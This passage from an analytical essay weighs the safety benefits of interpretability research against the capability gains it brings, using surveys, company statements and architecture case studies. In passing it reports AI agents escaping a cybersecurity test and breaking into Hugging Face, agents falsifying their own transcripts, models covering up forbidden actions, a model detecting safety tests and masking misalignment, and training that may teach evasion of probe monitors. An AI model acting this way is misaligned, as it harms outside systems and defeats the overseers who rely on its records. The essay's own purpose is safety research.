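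Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", and 17% agreed. This is nearly the reverse of asking whether safety work advances capabilities. Those who disagreed may think that safety work speeds up AI progress or has no effect on it. The statement also combines two claims, so some may have disagreed only because they don't think safety work wastes time.

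One survey asked safety researchers directly whether funding a type of research would be good or bad overall, but the research was on measuring what language models can do, not interpretability. Ajeya Cotra (2023) describes it in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*. Before Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, offered money for this research, Cotra polled 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI. Cotra expected the research to make powerful AI arrive sooner. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. One respondent volunteered that they felt less sure about interpretability, which they guessed was net positive, though they were very uncertain.

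This poll has two drawbacks as a model for a survey of interpretability. It was not anonymous, and a commenter objected that the person asking had a lot of influence over funding in the field. It also asked for a single overall verdict, which combines S, t and h, so people who disagree only about h can give opposite answers.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey in which people estimate both how much interpretability helps safety and how much it advances capabilities.

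### Can people judge a speed-up?

Such a survey would be worth running only if people can tell how much something sped up their work. The best evidence on this comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools by the evaluation group METR.

Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on that task. This produced completion times for 246 tasks. Afterwards, the developers estimated how much AI had helped them overall.

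On average, the developers forecast that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it, and after the study they believed it had taken 80. It had actually taken 119. The outside forecasters, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, were even further off. They expected about 61 or 62 minutes, although the researchers paid them more for accurate answers.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about how much difference AI made, and a survey about interpretability would have to measure that kind of difference.

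The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, not necessarily to current ones. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

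This problem is worse for interpretability. A developer can switch off a coding tool for an afternoon, but someone who has learned about induction heads can't go back to designing architectures without knowing about them.

People's estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people can quickly do a lot of extra work that isn't worth much. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

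METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's possible explanations resemble those for the sceptical interpretability researchers. The staff's estimates may be more accurate because they know about the earlier trial, they may give that trial too much weight, or they may do different work. METR leans weakly towards the view that their estimates are more accurate.

None of this shows that people would overestimate the effect of interpretability. A developer may overrate a tool because it feels helpful, but an engineer who has forgotten where an idea came from may give its source too little credit. These errors matter for N mainly when S and t are off by different factors. Doubling both would leave the break-even value S / t and the sign of N unchanged. But suppose the true values are S = 3, t = 1 and h = 2, so that N = 3 − 2 = +1. If safety researchers report S correctly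 while engineers double t, the survey will give N = 3 − 4 = −1. Different people would usually estimate S and t, so there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

### Better questions

A more useful survey would ask about particular decisions. The surveyor would draw these at random from a team's records, because people who choose their own examples will remember the successes. For each decision, someone who took part would answer the following questions.

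1. Your team chose this design (or delayed this release, or changed this training method). Which research findings, if any, did you rely on?
2. Suppose that this particular finding had not been available. What would you have done instead? Give a probability for each possibility.
3. How many months later would you have reached an equally good result? Give a best guess, and a range that you think has an 80% chance of containing the answer. "No delay" and "never" are allowed.
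4. What did the decision change, and by how much? Examples are the cost of training, a test score, or an unwanted behaviour that you removed.
5. If the finding exposed a safety problem, how likely is it that you would have caught the problem in another way before it did harm?

The opening question does not mention interpretability, so that respondents won't look for it. Questions 2 and 3 ask for probabilities because a best guess can leave out most of the effect. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the team would have made the same choice at the same time, a 20% chance of a three-month delay and a 10% chance of a year's delay. The engineer's best guess is no delay, but the expected delay is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.8 months.

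How much sooner a finding lets developers make one decision can differ from t, which is how far ahead the finding puts AI overall. If a finding lets developers adopt a cheaper design six months early, and that design is equivalent to about two weeks of ordinary progress, then t is about two weeks rather than six months. The survey needs question 4 because of this difference.

Different people should answer different parts of the survey. Engineers know how they chose a design, but they may know little about safety. A third of Field's respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard the name. Auditors and incident investigators are better placed to answer question 5. Respondents don't need to estimate h, because readers can use their own estimates.

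METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about AI tools rather than the people who use them, because managers and researchers may be less biased. That may help less with interpretability research, as a manager often won't know which paper gave an engineer an idea. It would be better to separately ask everyone who took part in a decision, and to report how many refused to answer. Companies might cooperate more readily if an outside group collected the answers and published only totals.

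### Checking the answers

A surveyor can settle the simplest points by checking documents. If an engineer says that a finding inspired a design, the notes the team wrote before choosing that design should mention the finding, or at least the idea. The surveyor should collect the answers before anyone looks at the notes.

Agreement between colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. In METR's trial, developers, economists and machine-learning experts all expected a speed-up and were wrong. Asking the same person for the same quantity in two ways is still useful because it exposes confusion. METR did this in its survey, and two questions that should have produced nearly equivalent answers did not.

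The surveyor should also ask about findings from outside interpretability that came out at about the same time. If engineers say that every finding saved them about four months, they are probably being polite and would say the same about any finding. A difference between their answers about interpretability and their answers about other findings would be useful.

The surveyor could test whether people can estimate delays by using discoveries that two teams made independently. Respondents would learn what the first team found and when, then estimate how much later the second team made the same discovery. The surveyor would leave out anyone who already knew the answer. Over twenty cases, about sixteen of the true answers should fall inside the 80% ranges. If only ten do, the respondents are overconfident, and readers should widen the ranges in the rest of the survey. The test cases would lean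 towards short delays, because they exclude discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

The strongest check is an experiment like METR's. Before releasing a new interpretability tool to its staff, a company could ask its engineers and auditors to predict how it will affect their work. It could then give the tool to a random half of the teams for three months and compare the predictions with the results. It would have to do this before people grew used to the tool and refused to work without it.

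## What AI companies say and what they leave out

A company could run such an experiment because it controls the work, and it already has most of the records that anyone estimating N would want. It knows which experiments came before a change of architecture, what its training runs cost before and after the change, and what people had read when they decided to release a model. If an interpretability result persuaded a team to drop some training data, the company probably still has the message in which someone suggested it.

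Companies can also estimate what a safety tool would have changed. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later conclusion that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system reads the reasoning that models write down, so it isn't interpretability. But estimating S also requires a tool, a harm, and a reasoned guess about what the tool would have changed.

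For interpretability, outsiders mostly have to rely on remarks by executives, posts by research teams, and the safety reports that companies choose to publish.

### Commercial value at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke about the commercial value of interpretability twice within two months in 2025. In March he gave an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, begins with the moderator remarking that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing" and asking for specific examples of how the mission had shaped the company's products and strategy.

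Amodei's first example was interpretability. He said that it had no commercial value for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and that such value was only now a distant prospect. Anthropic had kept a team on it anyway, despite fierce competition, because it considered understanding these models a public good. He added that "we published all of our work on it so others could benefit".

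Amodei had just been asked to show that Anthropic makes sacrifices when he said that interpretability had earned nothing. The less it had earned, the better it served as an example, so his remark is harder to believe than if he had been admitting a disappointment, as chief executives usually are when they say this about a research programme. It is still reasonable evidence that Anthropic had not been selling interpretability, since employees and customers could easily have contradicted him.

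Amodei's remark is poor evidence about C because it could be true even if C were large. An engineer may use a finding to make training cheaper without anyone calling that commercial value. C also includes gains made outside Anthropic, and Anthropic earned nothing from the architectures there that drew on induction heads.

In April, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions. One of his examples was mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He then told competitors that if they didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage, they should invest more in interpretability too. Because he wanted them to invest, he had a reason to make the advantage sound large. He was also describing a plan,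 so the essay isn't evidence that interpretability gave Anthropic an advantage.

The two statements are compatible because one was about the past and the other about the future. But it suited Amodei for the value to be low in March and high in April, so neither statement can be treated as a measurement of it.

Even an accurate figure for commercial value wouldn't be enough to work out C. Suppose a bank starts using Claude because Anthropic can now explain Claude's lending decisions. Anthropic earns more and may spend the money on training a larger model, but the explanations themselves don't make Claude more capable. If Anthropic instead used an interpretability finding to train the same model for 10% less money, that would be a capability gain, but customers wouldn't hear about it.

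In the same essay, Amodei asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would help people estimate S but not C, because it would not cover the use of interpretability to train better models.

### Two teams change course

Research teams are closer to the work than chief executives are, and two of the best-known interpretability teams have explained why they changed direction.

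In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems it thinks people must solve for artificial general intelligence to go well. It would measure its progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. For example, a team that wants to keep future models from detecting that they are being tested can first try to do this with a current model.

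The team's main regret concerned sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activations into many components that people can try to name, with only a few active at once. The researchers spent much of 2024 on them and made them better at reconstructing activations, but didn't know how good the reconstruction had to be to be useful. Nanda and colleagues now think they made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.

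*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the previous year, it moved towards research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less by reading what they write. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

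A team may change course even if its earlier research was useful, because it expects the new work to be worth more from now on. If the old plan was preventing 2 units of expected harm a year and a new one would prevent 5, the team should switch, but the old plan's benefit was still 2 units a year.

Lindsey mostly gives reasons of this kind, citing changes in AI that imply interpretability has become more urgent, and says little about what Anthropic's earlier work achieved. Nanda and colleagues also point to new opportunities, but they assess past work too, some of it harshly. Their account is therefore more useful for estimating S, although their harshest judgement covers one technique over about a year.

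The old research may also deserve some credit for the new. Nanda and colleagues argue that people who spent years on reverse engineering acquired skills, tools and tastes that are useful for other safety problems. But the success that impressed them most used a very simple method. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests, and partially succeeded by subtracting a pattern of activations associated with being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) contrasted this with the ambition of near-complete understanding, which he dismissed as useless. The earlier research doesn't seem to have supplied the method, though it may have trained the people who did such work.

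Some critics think the new approach will turn out worse. A commenter under the DeepMind post argued that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict the effects of mechanics before inventing it. If that is right, much of the benefit of fundamental interpretability research could still be to come, and a few disappointing years would be weak evidence against it. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pragmatic researchers have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever scores best, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

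These changes could also affect C. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that foundational insights carried the greatest risk of advancing capabilities, and teams that look for fewer of them may produce fewer. But a method that reliably changes a model's behaviour may be easier to turn into a better product. Neither announcement helps to decide between these possibilities. A company that discovered that reverse engineering made training cheaper could have moved that research to another team without telling anybody.

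Another commenter on Nanda's post wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." Such silence is a source of selection bias, because teams that publish their reasons for changing course may differ from teams that stop without explanation. A company that drops a line of research because it failed has little reason to announce it.

### Which uses become public

Amodei (2026) gives an unusually direct account of why companies publicise safety work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

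Amodei presents this as a way to spread good practices, and it may well be one. It also means a company gains by announcing that it used interpretability to catch a problem, whereas announcing that it used interpretability to make a model more capable would mainly help its competitors.

The large AI laboratories have restricted what they publish about capabilities. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. OpenAI left the architecture, hardware and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

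Anthropic's policy makes N harder to estimate. The company publishes its interpretability findings, but if its engineers use one to improve a model, that work counts as capabilities research and stays private. The policy may well reduce C by slowing the spread of such improvements, but it also withholds the evidence an outsider could have used to estimate C.

The resulting distortion is easy to write down. Let p_S be the share of safety uses that companies make public, and p_C the share of capability uses. If each ratio compares the number of safety uses with the number of capability uses, then

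published ratio = true ratio × (p_S / p_C)

Suppose you search everything companies have published and find 16 safety uses and 2 capability uses, a ratio of 8. If companies are equally likely to publish both kinds, the true ratio is also 8. If they are 20 times as likely to publish a safety use, the true ratio is 0.4, so capability uses are more common. Nobody outside the companies knows how much more likely they are to publish one kind than the other, so we can't tell from the count which kind is more common, let alone which matters more.

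Firms that sell interpretability have a different incentive. They want customers to believe that looking inside a model will make it perform better, so they gain by advertising capability uses and choosing their most impressive cases. Their exaggeration probably doesn't offset the secrecy of the large laboratories, because a vendor that helps a customer adapt an existing model learns nothing about how OpenAI trained its latest one. The two groups also aren't fully separate, since Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups.

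Companies also emphasise different things to different audiences. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is addressed to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the filing understates both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Such sacrifices may worry shareholders even if they attract recruits. Comparing what Anthropic tells recruits and investors would be more informative than studying what it tells either group alone.

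### Grading a statement

Since nobody can avoid using company statements, it helps to have a consistent way of judging them. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Is it specific? A good statement names the finding, the model, and what people did differently.
2. Did the speaker make it at the time, rather than from memory?
3. Is it against the speaker's interest? This depends on the audience, as the CFR interview shows.
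4. Is it checkable? An outsider should be able to find out if it is false.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. A statement's timing and the speaker's interest in it affect how far you should trust the speaker, but you don't need that trust if you can check the statement yourself. A vague statement is of little use even if the speaker is sincere.

The table applies these questions to three statements.

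| Statement | Specific? | Made at the time? | Against interest? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: interpretability had no commercial value for about four years | Partly | No | No | Only with Anthropic's records |
| Nanda: sparse autoencoders lose to simpler methods at detecting a known concept | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Anthropic: suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests raised its measured misalignment from 0% to about 8% | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only with access to the model's activations |

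Amodei was looking back over a stated period of four years, but he didn't say what he would have counted as commercial value. The remark helped him with that audience, for the reasons above.

Nanda's statement does best because it names a technique and a task, and anyone with an openly available model can repeat the comparison. Before the change of direction, the team had already published negative results on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda had told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He had some reason not to admit that his team had spent much of a year on a technique that performed worse than cruder ones, though the admission also makes the new strategy look wise. The statement lowers the estimate of S for one use of one technique. Nanda also said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, so it would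 be wrong to extend the result to all their uses.

The Sonnet 4.5 result came from a pre-release audit. Publishing it was mildly embarrassing for Anthropic because it revealed that the model's perfect score was misleading, but it also advertised the skill of the company's interpretability team. The result is good evidence that researchers used interpretability to correct a test. The two percentages don't show whether the corrected test led anyone to prevent harm, so they don't establish a contribution to S.

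None of these statements describes an interpretability finding that made a company's model more capable. A useful one might be, "In May we changed how our model handles long documents because of this analysis, and training became 8% cheaper." That statement would be specific. It would also help the company's competitors and weaken its claim that interpretability is safety research, so companies are unlikely to make such a statement, but it would be credible if they did.

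### What outside evaluators can see

One way to address the problem is to let outsiders examine the companies' records. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this sentence as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete.

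Amodei had his own reasons for saying so, since he was promoting a policy that he wanted governments to impose on Anthropic's competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei's essay appeared. But Amodei's motives hardly matter here, because anyone can see that companies write their own reports.

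Anthropic had tried a limited version of outside review before, in a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work (Anthropic, 2025). The report included a review by METR, but Anthropic redacted some of the text.

The new arrangements with outside evaluators go further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential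 information and ask for delays.

Whether this will help to estimate N depends on what the evaluators look for. Amodei proposes that they report incidents, help assess the alignment of finished models and the processes that train them, and check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. That should produce better evidence about S. For example, if a company claims to monitor a model with probes, an evaluator could find out whether the probes are running and whether anyone acts on their readings.

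The prospects for C are worse. Evaluators who examine how a company trains its models might well find a record that an interpretability finding led to an improvement. But their task is to judge whether the training is safe, so they have no particular reason to report why it became cheaper. If they did, a cheaper training method would be the kind of confidential information that a company would want to redact.

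Outsiders may learn little about interpretability even when they are on site, as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. Some agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

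Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's own 51-page report didn't contain them either. This is a crude test, since an investigator could describe an analysis of a model's internals in other words. But METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, so there was probably no such analysis.

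Cases like this are useful because companies rarely publicise when they did not use a tool. This one suggests that interpretability prevented nothing in one of the most serious AI incidents so far, but it is weaker evidence about what interpretability could have done. Henry thinks the model's internals went unexamined partly because the tools are still at an early stage, and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques do not work well on complex behaviour by large models. Anthropic, by contrast, has used its interpretability team to investigate its own models' attacks on outside systems, according to Lindsey. Someone who saw only one of the two companies' investigations would misjudge how much the industry relies on interpretability.

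Readers will also need to know who the evaluators are and what they could examine. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of AI evaluation reports, found that most omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had. The omission would matter in OpenAI's case because Goodfire, as an interpretability company, has an interest in finding that interpretability is useful. Evaluators also need to list how many passages a company removed and what each was about, so that readers can at least tell whether the evaluators found no capability uses or the company took them out.

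## Case studies of findings that were built into models

University groups and the makers of open models publish their designs, so outsiders can study some uses of interpretability findings to improve capabilities without seeing any company's records. These outsiders can identify a finding that was built into a model and work out what it changed.

A case study starts by identifying the finding and the date it became public. The researcher then picks a specific design decision, such as a new kind of layer, and looks for evidence that the finding led to it, such as a statement by the designers, notes from the time, or a test they borrowed. To learn whether the decision helped, the researcher compares models that differ only in that decision. The last and hardest step is to estimate when somebody would have made the same decision without the finding. The forum arguments of 2023 rarely went beyond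 evidence that a finding had influenced a design.

### Induction heads and H3

Anthropic researchers described induction heads in December 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, published by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in March 2022, gave six lines of evidence that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. The evidence was causal for small models made only of attention layers and correlational for larger ones. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, highlights one of the six, that induction heads appear at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in in-context learning.

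The design decision came nine months later. In a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. A state space model instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it at each token. This takes much less computation for long texts, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

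In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears once in a string of 30 symbols and again at the end, and the model has to output whatever followed the marker the first time. Guessing would score 5%. A small attention model scored 100%, while two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), scored 35.6% and 6.8%. In the second task, associative recall, the model has to output the number that was paired with a given letter earlier in the string. S4D and GSS did better on this task but still scored well below attention.

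Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens at different places in the text. They built a layer called H3 to supply both. It keeps a short record of recent tokens, uses multiplication to check for a match, and stores what followed the match in a longer-lasting memory. H3 scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on the second.

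The evidence of influence is very strong, because the paper takes its tasks from the research on induction heads and explains the layer as a way of solving them. The test of whether the layer helped is how well models that use it predict ordinary text. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. All the models had about 125 million parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens.

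| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer, for comparison | | 20.6 (attention throughout) |

In the first column, H3 is far ahead of its rivals and almost level with the Transformer. In the second, GSS with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for H3, even though GSS had failed the induction-head task almost completely. Presumably the attention layers did the recall that GSS could not. The insight from induction heads therefore gained about 3 points in a model without attention but only 0.2 in a hybrid, the kind of model developers went on to build.

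The H3 paper also introduced FlashConv, a faster way of running state space layers on graphics chips that did not come from interpretability research. Crediting induction heads with all of H3's speed would therefore overstate how much interpretability contributed to capabilities.

### Hyena, Based and Mamba

Two of H3's designers, Fu and Dao, also worked on its successor, Hyena. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) write in *Hyena Hierarchy* that their test tasks are "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made the tasks harder by using longer strings and more distinct symbols. On strings of 131,000 symbols, Hyena recalled the right answer 97.2% of the time, while no other design that could run at that length passed 3%.

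The toy tasks took little compute, and Poli and colleagues found that designs ranked in the same order on them as on real text. A designer could therefore reject a bad idea without training a full language model. This is the clearest public example of interpretability speeding up the search for architectures, rather than supplying an architecture itself.

Hyena's headline result is that it matched a Transformer while using 20% less training compute. In the detailed figures, the saving is about 18% at 355 million parameters and almost zero for the smaller models, and the researchers tested no models above a billion parameters. The saving also depends on the length of the training texts, because Hyena reduces only the compute used to compare tokens.

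Based is a third design from the same Stanford circle. It grew out of *Zoology* (2023), in which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models and found that designs like H3 and Hyena still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They traced 82% of the gap to recalling things mentioned earlier in the text. The original toy task was too easy because it tested recall of one item at the end of a string, whereas real text requires recalling many items at unpredictable places. The team wrote a harder version of the task. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) then introduced Based, which combines exact attention over a short window with an approximation of attention over the whole text that takes less compute. At 1.3 billion parameters, Based matched the best efficient designs in perplexity and beat them by about 6 percentage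 points on tasks that need recall.

Orgad and colleagues also write that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a state space design from late 2023, by shaping the mechanism that determines what it stores. This somewhat overstates the evidence. Mamba's designers, who included Dao, tested it on an induction-head task, but they also present the mechanism as a generalisation of gating, which recurrent networks had used since the 1990s.

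The four designs are closer to one case than to four independent ones, because they come from one overlapping group of researchers. If that group had not read Anthropic's work, all four might have looked different.

### How soon others would have got there

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post about H3 and Hyena, quotes Hyena's designers as saying that their work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of Transformers. That sentence isn't in the acknowledgments of the April 2023 version of the Hyena paper. Whatever its source, people are generous when they thank others, and "not possible without" is rarely a careful estimate of how much later the work would have been done without that research.

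The dates suggest that without the research on induction heads, the design would have been delayed only briefly. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, so one of the two tasks was already six years old and did not come from work on induction heads. Google researchers had published GSS, including a version combined with attention, by the middle of 2022. Any engineer who compared the two kinds of model on long documents would also have noticed that state space models failed to recall names.

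The research on induction heads gave designers a reason to believe that this small skill mattered for language in general. Without it, a designer might have spent longer on other explanations, such as poor tuning. A delay of several months seems plausible, but not several years, though this is a judgement based on dates.

### Did the designs reach the frontier?

The 2023 post predicted that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten AI timelines much, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Lawrence Chan, who had written a post with Hobbhahn on publishing interpretability research, partly in response to H3, agreed in a comment. Chan knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had survived scaling up, and thought that added structure almost never survives it.

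Taken literally, the forecast about H3 and Hyena has held for language. But Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA released in 2025, uses a descendant of Hyena. This use in biology matters because h depends on which capabilities speed up.

The forecast looks wrong for the wider family. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) both use linear attention, a recurrent form that takes less compute, in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. In February 2026 Alibaba used the same kind of hybrid in Qwen3.5, a flagship model with 397 billion parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron models combine attention with Mamba layers. The Chinese company MiniMax also built large hybrids in early 2025, but it went back to full attention that October, citing weaknesses in complex reasoning. It is not publicly known whether the leading closed models are hybrids,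 because their makers don't publish the architecture.

Kimi Linear provides the best measurement of how much the change helps. Moonshot trained it and a full-attention model by the same recipe and estimated that the hybrid used training compute about 1.16 times as efficiently. The hybrid also generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Alibaba published larger efficiency gains for Qwen3-Next, but they are confounded because it changed several other things at once.

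The layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear rely on the "delta rule", by which a model subtracts what its memory already holds under a key before writing something new. The rule dates from 1960, and researchers applied it to linear attention in 2021, before anyone had described induction heads, so neither step came from work on induction heads. Interpretability's clearest influence was on the testing. Moonshot tested its Kimi Linear layer on the harder recall task from *Zoology*, which descends from the tasks that Fu and colleagues used. So the forecast failed, but this adds less to C than it first appears to.

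### Attention with nowhere to go

Attention weights within a head must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Trained models usually settle on the first few tokens, which are called attention sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named them in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), after noticing that models broke down when software deleted the oldest tokens to save memory, and that keeping just the first four of them prevented this.

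The fix has since moved into the architecture. In gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, each head has a learned number b that takes up weight without pointing at any token. If sᵢ is the head's score for token i, the weight on that token is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

When b is large compared with the scores, all the weights can be close to zero and the head effectively does nothing. OpenAI's model card refers to the research on attention sinks, which documents its influence, but the card doesn't compare models with and without b, so it doesn't show whether b helped. Alibaba's researchers published such a comparison for another remedy, a gate that can switch off a head's output. In their experiments, the gate cut the share of attention going to the first token from about 47% to 5% and improved performance. Qwen3-Next uses this gate.

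In June 2023, researchers at Qualcomm described heads that learn to do nothing. The programmer Evan Miller proposed a version of the formula above in July, and Xiao and colleagues published in September. If any one of the three had not done this work, the idea would have been delayed by about three months at most. But all three looked inside models, and without any such research the idea might have taken much longer to appear. The effect of removing one paper can therefore differ greatly from the effect of removing a whole field, and a funder deciding about a whole field needs to know the second.

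*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), by Darcet, Oquab and colleagues at Meta, described a related problem in image models. About 2% of the patches in an image had abnormally large activations. Probes showed that these patches had lost information about their own position and contents but held more about the image as a whole. The model was apparently using patches of plain background to hold intermediate results. When the researchers gave it a few blank tokens, called registers, the abnormal patches disappeared, and one model's score at locating objects without labels rose from about 35% to 55%. Meta kept the registers in DINOv3, its 2025 image model. The link between the interpretability finding and the improvement is clear here because the probes identified the cause, the cause suggested the remedy, and the comparison isolated the remedy's effect.

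### Early exit

In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist published the logit lens, which applies a language model's final step to its intermediate layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The right token often appears well before the last layer. An obvious use is to let the model skip the remaining layers on easy tokens.

Meta's *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) first read predictions off each layer of a model and found, in one example, that tokens needed about 23 of the 32 layers on average. It then trained models to reach their predictions in earlier layers and used the later layers to check them, which made the models up to about twice as fast on some tasks.

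However, the logit lens can't have been the source of the idea of early exits, because computer scientists had built image classifiers with them by 2016 and a Transformer with them by 2019. It may have helped engineers see how much computation they could save, which would justify a small entry in C.

### Probes as training rewards

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false statements. The probes read the model's activations and flag claims that it has probably made up. During training, the researchers rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing those claims. When the probes also ran during use, the trained model was 58% less likely to state falsehoods. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

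This result belongs in both S and C. Fewer invented drug doses means less harm, but reliability is also much of what separates a chatbot from an agent that can work alone. If a task requires 20 correct statements in a row and the model gets each one wrong 10% of the time, it will finish 12% of such tasks. Cutting the error rate by 58%, to 4.2%, raises that to 42%, whatever the tasks are for. Training on a probe may also teach a model to evade detection by the probe, which would make the probe less useful as a safety monitor.

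An analyst should count this case under both safety and capabilities, and estimate separately how much harm fewer falsehoods prevent and how much progress greater reliability brings. Counting it only under the heading the researchers prefer would let their choice of label decide which one the work helped more.

### Grading the cases

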